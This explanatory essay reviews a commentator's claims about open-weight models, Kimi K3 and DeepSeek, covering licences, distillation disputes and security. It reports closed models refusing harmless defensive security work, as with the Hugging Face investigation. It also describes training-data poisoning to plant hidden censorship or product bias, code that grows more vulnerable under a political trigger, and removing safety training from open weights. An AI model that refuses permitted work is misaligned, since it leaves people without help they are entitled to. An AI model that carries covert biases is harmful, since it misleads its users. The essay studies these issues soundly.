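Moonshot made its terms stricter with K3, according to the two licences Willison quotes. Since K2, in July 2025, Moonshot had used the MIT licence but required large businesses to display the model's name. It no longer calls K3's licence a modified MIT licence. A company that sells access to models as a service now needs a separate agreement with Moonshot to use K3 commercially if it and its affiliates have had revenue of more than $20 million over any 12 months.

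The new threshold is much lower than the old one of $20 million a month. A company above it now also needs Moonshot's agreement, whereas before it only had to display a name. This weakens Browne's argument about competition, because the largest hosts are best able to run K3 cheaply and they now have to negotiate with Moonshot. Moonshot could use these agreements to limit discounts, although the matching prices on OpenRouter do not prove that it has. DeepSeek imposed no such condition on R1. The amount of competition that open weights allow therefore depends on the licence as well as on access to the files.

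### Harvey's margins

Retraining has also attracted companies outside software development. Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, saw its gross margin fall from about 50% at the start of 2026 to minus 50% by June, meaning that the cost of providing its service rose from about 50 cents to $1.50 for each dollar of revenue. *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (Constantin, 2026) repeats these figures from a Bloomberg report that relied on an unnamed source. Customers began using Harvey's agents much more after an update in March, and its token use rose twentyfold during the year.

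In August, Harvey released its own model, built by retraining Kimi K3, and the company's gross margin then became positive again. This fits Browne's view that open weights let companies escape the prices of closed models, but the new model may not be the only reason. Harvey changed other parts of its AI use at the same time, and it declined to comment on its finances.

Decagon, which makes customer-service agents, sends 80% of its queries to its own models. The finance company Ramp is considering training one, an idea that its co-chief executive, Karim Atiyeh, said had made "absolutely no sense a year ago". Retraining a model is expensive up front, so it saves money only if a company has enough work for the model's lower running costs to cover the expense.

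These companies may still need to buy closed models. Anthropic said on a slide at an investor event that Harvey still needed Opus for its hardest tasks. Anthropic has an interest in making that claim, but the claim is consistent with Browne's ranking of K3 behind Fable.

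## Browne's arguments about distillation, security and bans

### Where DeepSeek's training data came from

In the R1 video, Browne attributed DeepSeek's low costs to its use of generated data. OpenAI and Anthropic had collected their training text while it was still free from sites such as Reddit and Twitter. Those sites later restricted access, so a newcomer could not gather the same material. But Browne reasoned that OpenAI's models retained most of its value, and that DeepSeek had asked those models questions and trained on the answers.

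He compared the process to video compression, according to GoTranscript. Compressing raw footage takes a lot of computing power, while playing the compressed file takes little. OpenAI had already paid to condense the web into a model. DeepSeek could use that model to produce tidier data, which was easier to condense again. As a sign of this, Browne mentioned that V3 used to identify itself as GPT-4.

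By 2024, people had posted so many ChatGPT answers online that a model could pick up that habit from ordinary web pages. The figures in DeepSeek's technical report on V3 also count against Browne's account. The company trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. Generating that much text with GPT-4o would have cost $148 million at OpenAI's price at the time, $10 per million output tokens. DeepSeek put the cost of the whole training run at $5.6 million, not counting earlier research.

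DeepSeek did use generated answers in a later, much smaller stage of about 1.5 million examples, but reported that they came from its own models. It credited V3's low training cost to engineering, such as doing much of the arithmetic at lower precision and using only a fraction of the parameters for each token. It credited R1's reasoning to reinforcement learning. Using fewer parameters per token also lowers the price to customers, since the cost of producing a token depends on how much of the model runs, not on where the training data came from.

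OpenAI told the Financial Times in late January 2025 that it had seen some evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models, but did not publish it. When Nature published the R1 paper that September, DeepSeek's researchers acknowledged that V3's web data contained many answers written by OpenAI models, but denied deliberately adding such text in the last phase of V3's initial training. Browne was therefore right that OpenAI's output had reached DeepSeek's models, but he probably exaggerated how much it contributed to their quality and low cost.

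### Hidden bias

Browne also warned that whoever generates the training data can decide what a model never learns. He imagined a government that disliked the cartoon Piglet, presumably a stand-in for Winnie-the-Pooh, whom Chinese censors have blocked because people compare him to President Xi Jinping. A developer could instruct the model producing the data never to mention Piglet. A second model trained on that data would not know the character existed, and no later instruction from a user could restore that knowledge.

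Developers could also use the same method to promote things they favored. One who preferred Vue to React, two rival tools for building web pages, could generate only examples that recommend Vue. Outsiders would not notice, because DeepSeek did not publish its data. If the model was also the cheapest good one available, programmers would build on it and spread its biases. Browne suspected that this was one reason for DeepSeek's low prices, though he called the idea conspiratorial and offered no evidence for it.

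Later tests confirmed that DeepSeek's models were biased. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported in September 2025 that they repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models it tested. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes something close to Browne's mechanism. It reports that DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thought DeepSeek probably wanted the alternatives for training its own models to avoid those subjects.

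The bias was easier to find and undo than Browne feared. In February 2025, the search company Perplexity released a retrained version of R1 that answered many questions the original had refused. Perplexity could retrain the model only because DeepSeek had published the weights.

Browne was too relaxed in thinking that such biases would hardly matter for programming. The security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that R1 wrote code with serious vulnerabilities 19% of the time in its baseline test, and 27% of the time when the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike suggested that training the model to avoid political subjects might have had side effects elsewhere, but did not conclude that DeepSeek had intended them. Such side effects would be harder to detect than a refusal.

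### The accusation against Moonshot

The argument over distillation became a diplomatic dispute in July 2026. Reuters' *China's Moonshot tapped Anthropic's Fable for latest AI model, official says* (2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, who wrote on 22 July that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3. He also accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia servers in Thailand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. CyberScoop noted that Kratsios did not explain how the government knew about the distillation.

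China's commerce ministry rejected the charge and said companies in both countries commonly use distillation, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. Browne made a similar point in his second K3 video. According to YouTube Summaries, his example was Anthropic's Sonnet 5, a cheaper model that he said had learned from the company's most capable one. Cursor had likewise retrained Kimi on its own data.

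But in Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), Kratsios calls legitimate distillation vital to open innovation and objects to covert copying on an industrial scale. Anthropic makes the same distinction. The dispute was over whether Moonshot had permission and whether it had used deception to get access. Browne recognised part of this. He considered it questionable, though defensible, for a paying customer to train a competitor on a model's answers, and he acknowledged that Chinese companies could reach Fable only through dubious resellers.

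### Whether Moonshot had enough time

Browne argued that Fable became public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and that nobody can train a leading model in two weeks. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, made the same argument with the same dates.

Both dates are wrong. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) dates Fable's release to 9 June. Anthropic suspended the model on 12 June, after the US government imposed export controls on it, and restored access on 1 July. CSET dates K3's release to 16 July. Moonshot therefore had 37 days between the two releases, although Fable was available for only about 18 of them.

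Five weeks is still too short to train a model of K3's size from scratch, so Browne was right that copying Fable could not explain all of K3. But a developer can add another model's answers near the end of training, and Moonshot could also have begun with answers from older Claude models. Browne mentioned a public collection of more than two million Fable responses on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. He took it as proof that Anthropic could not keep Fable's outputs to itself, but it also shows how quickly a developer could have obtained them.

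### Whether the labs are hypocrites

Browne found it incoherent for Anthropic to complain about copying after agreeing to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over its use of copyrighted books. But the settlement concerned pirated copies. The judge had already ruled in June 2025 that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, so Anthropic is not claiming a right that courts have denied to everyone else. Moonshot's defenders also pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

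The objection is stronger as a complaint about fairness. An AI company may train on an author's book without permission, then use its terms of service to stop others from training on what the model writes. Willison (2026), in *110 posts tagged “ai-in-china”*, quotes a proposal from the technology analyst Ben Thompson to treat both cases alike by having Congress declare that collecting training data is fair use and forbid terms that ban distillation, at least by American companies. Such a law would not legalise using stolen credit cards or fake accounts, the basis of Anthropic's more serious accusations.

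### Anthropic's evidence

In February 2026, before K3 existed, Anthropic accused Moonshot of using hundreds of fraudulent accounts for more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude, many aimed at tool use and coding. Anthropic identified Moonshot partly by matching details in the requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

A second report followed on 11 September, nearly two months after K3's release. According to a news item on the Chinese financial site 金融界, *偷把用户请求转接Claude？* (2026), Anthropic counted more than 23 million exchanges by Moonshot between May and July, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Moonshot had secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and collected the replies, while the customers thought they were using Kimi.

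If those exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens, they would total 46 billion tokens, or about 0.3% of the text DeepSeek used to train V3. That is far too little to train a model from scratch. But there are about 15 times as many exchanges as there were examples in the later stage of V3's training, so they could considerably change how an already trained model reasons or uses tools.

The evidence does not prove Kratsios's specific claim about Fable. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that the campaigns traced to particular Chinese labs targeted Opus models. It mentions one distillation case involving a model of Fable's class, but its overview does not name the lab. Anthropic cannot see how much of the collected text Moonshot trained on, or how much that training improved K3. Anthropic also competes with Moonshot, and outsiders cannot inspect Anthropic's account records.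 Still, two detailed reports make large-scale distillation of Claude by Moonshot much more likely than it seemed when Browne made his video.

The September report also contradicts Browne's claim that, because Anthropic does not provide Claude's reasoning traces, Chinese labs could learn only from its finished answers. Some labs had found ways to extract the traces. If Moonshot was sending customers' requests to Claude in July, tests of K3 on Moonshot's own service could have measured Claude instead. This could also have affected Browne's day with K3, but the model he used was willing to do security work that Fable refuses, which suggests that he was mostly using K3. Tests by other hosts, which ran the downloaded weights themselves, avoid this problem.

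### Distillation and chip controls

Anthropic's larger argument is that distillation lets Chinese labs build better models than they otherwise could under US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Training a leading model from scratch takes huge numbers of chips, while distillation takes fewer because the student model learns from answers that another company has already paid to produce. Anthropic says the resulting progress makes the restrictions look less effective than they are.

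In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, chief executive Dario Amodei writes that distillation cannot put China ahead but can bring it within a few months of the US. K3's lag of roughly four to six months fits this, but good engineering or smuggled chips could produce a similar lag. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than the labs had collected. It has not shown how far behind K3 would be without Claude.

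Browne replied that distilling Fable is not enough to produce a good model. This is true, since anyone could download the two million Fable responses and hardly anyone has built a K3. However, Anthropic's argument requires only that distillation saves a capable lab some computing. Browne also pointed out that Moonshot was building a data centre with Chinese chips, so further restrictions would mostly deprive American companies of a customer. But if Moonshot did go to Thailand for Nvidia servers, it still found Chinese chips inadequate.

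### Nvidia's letter and Amodei's reply

On 24 July, Nvidia published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter defending open-weight models. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* notes that the letter appeared four days after reports that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models. The letter never mentions China. It argues that open weights lower costs, increase competition and free customers from dependence on a single supplier. It acknowledges that nobody can recall weights after release, but opposes a prohibition. It also calls distillation a widely used technique and asks for targeted legal measures against unlawful copying.

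Google and OpenAI did not sign the letter at first but joined over the weekend. That left Anthropic the only leading American developer to refuse, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August and credited Microsoft with organising the letter. Browne supported its argument but noticed that its requests, such as more computing power for start-ups and researchers, would all help Nvidia sell chips.

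Amodei replied on Monday 27 July that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He argued that banning American businesses from using them would not stop criminals or the Chinese army, and that harmless open-weight models are a public good. He asked instead for tighter chip controls, action against industrial-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

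Browne, who was then paying for four $200 Claude subscriptions, answered in a video summarized in YouTube Summaries' *Nvidia's open-weights letter and Anthropic's refusal to sign* (2026). He thought Amodei sincerely believed that only Anthropic could develop AI safely and was uncomfortable with capable models on other people's servers. He did not think Amodei was protecting Anthropic's revenue. Browne would have welcomed a reply limited to chips and safety testing, but he found the demand about distillation petty. He said he would believe Anthropic had changed when a widely admired open-weight model came out and the company went two weeks without mentioning distillation.

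Browne thought Anthropic's real objection was to the letter's defence of distillation, but Amodei's text does not support this. Amodei agrees with the signatories that targeted legal and commercial measures are the right response, and says he is asking for them. He disputes their claims that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and help defenders more than attackers. The September report also makes the complaint about distillation harder to call petty, particularly since some of the forwarded conversations contained customers' names, email addresses and company data.

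### Security work that closed models refuse

Browne had his own security worries. In his first K3 review, as summarised by YouTube Summaries, he said the model completed an offensive security audit, a search for weaknesses an attacker could use. Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol often refuse such work. Moonshot had not published a system card, which reports a developer's safety tests, and its release page did not contain the word "safety".

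Refusals also hinder people defending their own systems. Anthropic set Fable's filters to block many harmless security requests so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. Browne gave the example of Hugging Face, which an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into during the summer. When Hugging Face's staff investigated the break-in, the leading closed models refused to help, so they used the open-weight GLM-5.2. Browne supported the programmes that give trusted defenders access to less restricted closed models, but thought they moved too slowly. He argued that defenders need open-weight models as a fallback until those programmes improve.

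The Hugging Face case shows that defenders can benefit from open weights, but not that they benefit more than attackers do. In software, a defender who finds a flaw first can often fix it quickly. Amodei's main counterexample is biology, where a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while vaccines and other defences take years. He wants developers to test for such abilities before release. Browne agreed with universal testing, so he and Amodei are closer on this than Browne's criticism suggests.

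Open-weight models became better at attacking software within months. In September 2026, Anthropic's security researchers tested several models on 100 tasks that required a complete attack on a piece of software. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of its attempts, compared with 6% for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the general public. Willison records that the previous version, GLM-5.2, never succeeded.

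The change unsettled some supporters of open models. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*, Lambert (2026) and his co-host Florian Brand ask whether they had been wrong about the cybersecurity risk. Lambert had earlier argued that even an open-weight Mythos would have been fine. Safety training offers limited protection because anyone with the weights can train a model to stop refusing, and some companies already sell access to such altered models. Browne's worry in July therefore looks better founded now. His case for defensive use is also stronger, since defenders face more capable attackers.

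### US policy on Chinese models

The US government first targeted distillation. On 23 April 2026, Kratsios issued a memorandum accusing Chinese companies of extracting the abilities of American models on an industrial scale, according to Fudan University. Reuters reported that in the same month the State Department ordered its diplomats to raise the practice with other governments.

After K3's release, an OpenAI employee predicted that the administration would do better to make Chinese models seem legally risky than to ban them. Browne thought this was accurate, though he did not want it to happen. A threat of sanctions can make a large company's lawyers reject a model that is still legal to use. By September, Washington had debated a ban and decided against it, according to Mozilla.

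T3 Chat could therefore keep offering Kimi, and Cursor could keep building on it. Action against individual Chinese companies remained possible, and Axios had pointed out in July that the distinction between legitimate and covert distillation could justify it without broad restrictions on open-weight models.
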